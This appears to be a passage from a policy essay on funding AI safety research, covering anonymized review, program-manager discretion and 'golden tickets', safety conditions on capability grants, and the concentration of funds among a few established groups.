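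Reviewers still correctly named the applicant or research group in 21.6% of the reviews with identities hidden. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* notes that early results and study designs reveal applicants' identities in narrow fields. AI safety is a small field, so reviewers might easily recognize its best-known groups but not unknown teams. Hiding names also makes it harder to check whether a team has the computers and staff to do the work. A funder could first review the ideas without names, then check the resources of the teams whose ideas it likes.

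### Backing one person's judgment

A program manager who can choose projects without a panel's approval could fund a team before it has much to show. This addresses the claim that safety work loses funding because it has less evidence of success. The US energy research agency ARPA-E already works this way. According to a study that Wang cites, its program directors tend to choose proposals that reviewers disagree about or call creative, and the projects they choose don't perform significantly worse in the short term.

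Kraprayoon proposes hiring AI researchers for fixed terms to give out small, fast grants for AI security and reliability. Together with support for young researchers, this would cost around $40 million a year, or $5 million to $10 million as a pilot. Kraprayoon notes that more than 10% of projects in an earlier NSF program of this kind had "transformative" results, but we can't tell whether fast grants did better than ordinary ones without the same figure for ordinary grants.

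A "golden ticket" similarly lets a reviewer save one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used such tickets since 2017, and NSF's budget request for 2027 proposes trials. Wang tested the reasoning behind them on 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected. One rule picked papers with a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer, and another picked those with the highest average scores. When each rule could pick a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted that year, the papers with high averages ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations, while those with one enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers picked by lottery.

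This suggests that a funder with extra money should usually just fund the next proposals in its ranking. But Wang inferred reviewers' enthusiasm from their scores, and a real reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research prevents accidents. If reviewers consistently undervalue safety proposals, going further down the ranking will mostly add capability projects, while a program manager who understands safety could correct the mistake.

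That manager could also make things worse. If they have little time, they may fund people they know or people trusted colleagues vouch for, and a good team in another country or at a small university may lack those connections. Fixed terms limit the damage, and so would a rule reserving part of each manager's budget for teams they haven't funded before.

### Safety conditions on capability grants

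A funder can also require capability teams to do some safety work, so that safety funding grows with capability funding. If NSF required AI grantees to spend 5% of their grants on testing and safeguards, that would be about $95 million a year at 2024 funding levels. The genome institute does something similar in some of its large medical programs. Benowitz says applicants to those programs must include research on ethical and social questions.

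US agencies rarely use this power. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, searched 40,514 federal grant notices from 2009 to 2024 for terms such as "machine learning". They found 407 that funded AI work or encouraged applicants to use AI. Only nine of these, about 2%, set conditions or review criteria specifically for AI.

Most of the conditions they describe required applicants to disclose how they would use AI, or discouraged or banned some uses. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a water pollution program. The National Institute of Justice set a condition closer to safety research in 2018, when it required teams building AI tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes so that outsiders could audit them.

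The study leaves out NSF, NIH and the military, so it offers little evidence about the biggest funders of AI research. AI also had such a small role in many of the 407 notices that special rules might have been pointless. Still, 25 of them involved areas such as policing, education and healthcare, where mistakes could affect people's rights.

Agencies have to set conditions before funding begins, because they can rarely add them later. Bateyko and Levy describe a federal housing program that helped local officials buy security cameras to reduce crime. Some officials used the cameras with facial recognition to track their tenants. The housing department said the officials had broken no rules, and it could only ban such surveillance in future grants.

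A safety condition on a grant can easily turn into paperwork. A team that has to spend 5% of its grant on testing may run a few standard benchmarks on its own model and report that everything went well. Paying an outside group to run the tests would be better, though slower, and the group would need access to the model. Complicated rules favor large labs with staff to handle them, so a condition meant to help safety research could make it harder for small teams to win grants.

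### The same few safety groups

A government can protect safety funding from capability research and still give most of it to a few established groups. Suppose a $20 million program gives four such groups $4 million each and divides the other $4 million among ten newcomers. The four groups then choose the research topics for 80% of the money. If all of them test chatbots for dangerous knowledge, risks from large numbers of AI agents interacting may get little attention.

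Funding can become concentrated gradually as early winners keep winning grants. Aagaard and colleagues cite a study that found NIH funding became more concentrated between 1985 and 2015. In the genome ethics program, an official review in 2000 criticized the narrow range of researchers taking part. Twenty years later, the institute renewed funding for three of its centers of excellence through a competition open only to existing centers. Continuity has value, and those centers may have deserved the money, but new groups had no chance to compete for it.

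A safety program could reserve part of its budget for people who have never had a safety grant, and choose among their good proposals by lottery. A quarter of the $20 million would pay for 12 grants of $400,000 each, the most NSF gives for early, exploratory ideas. The funder could also limit how much any one group receives, with exceptions for costly tests on the largest models.
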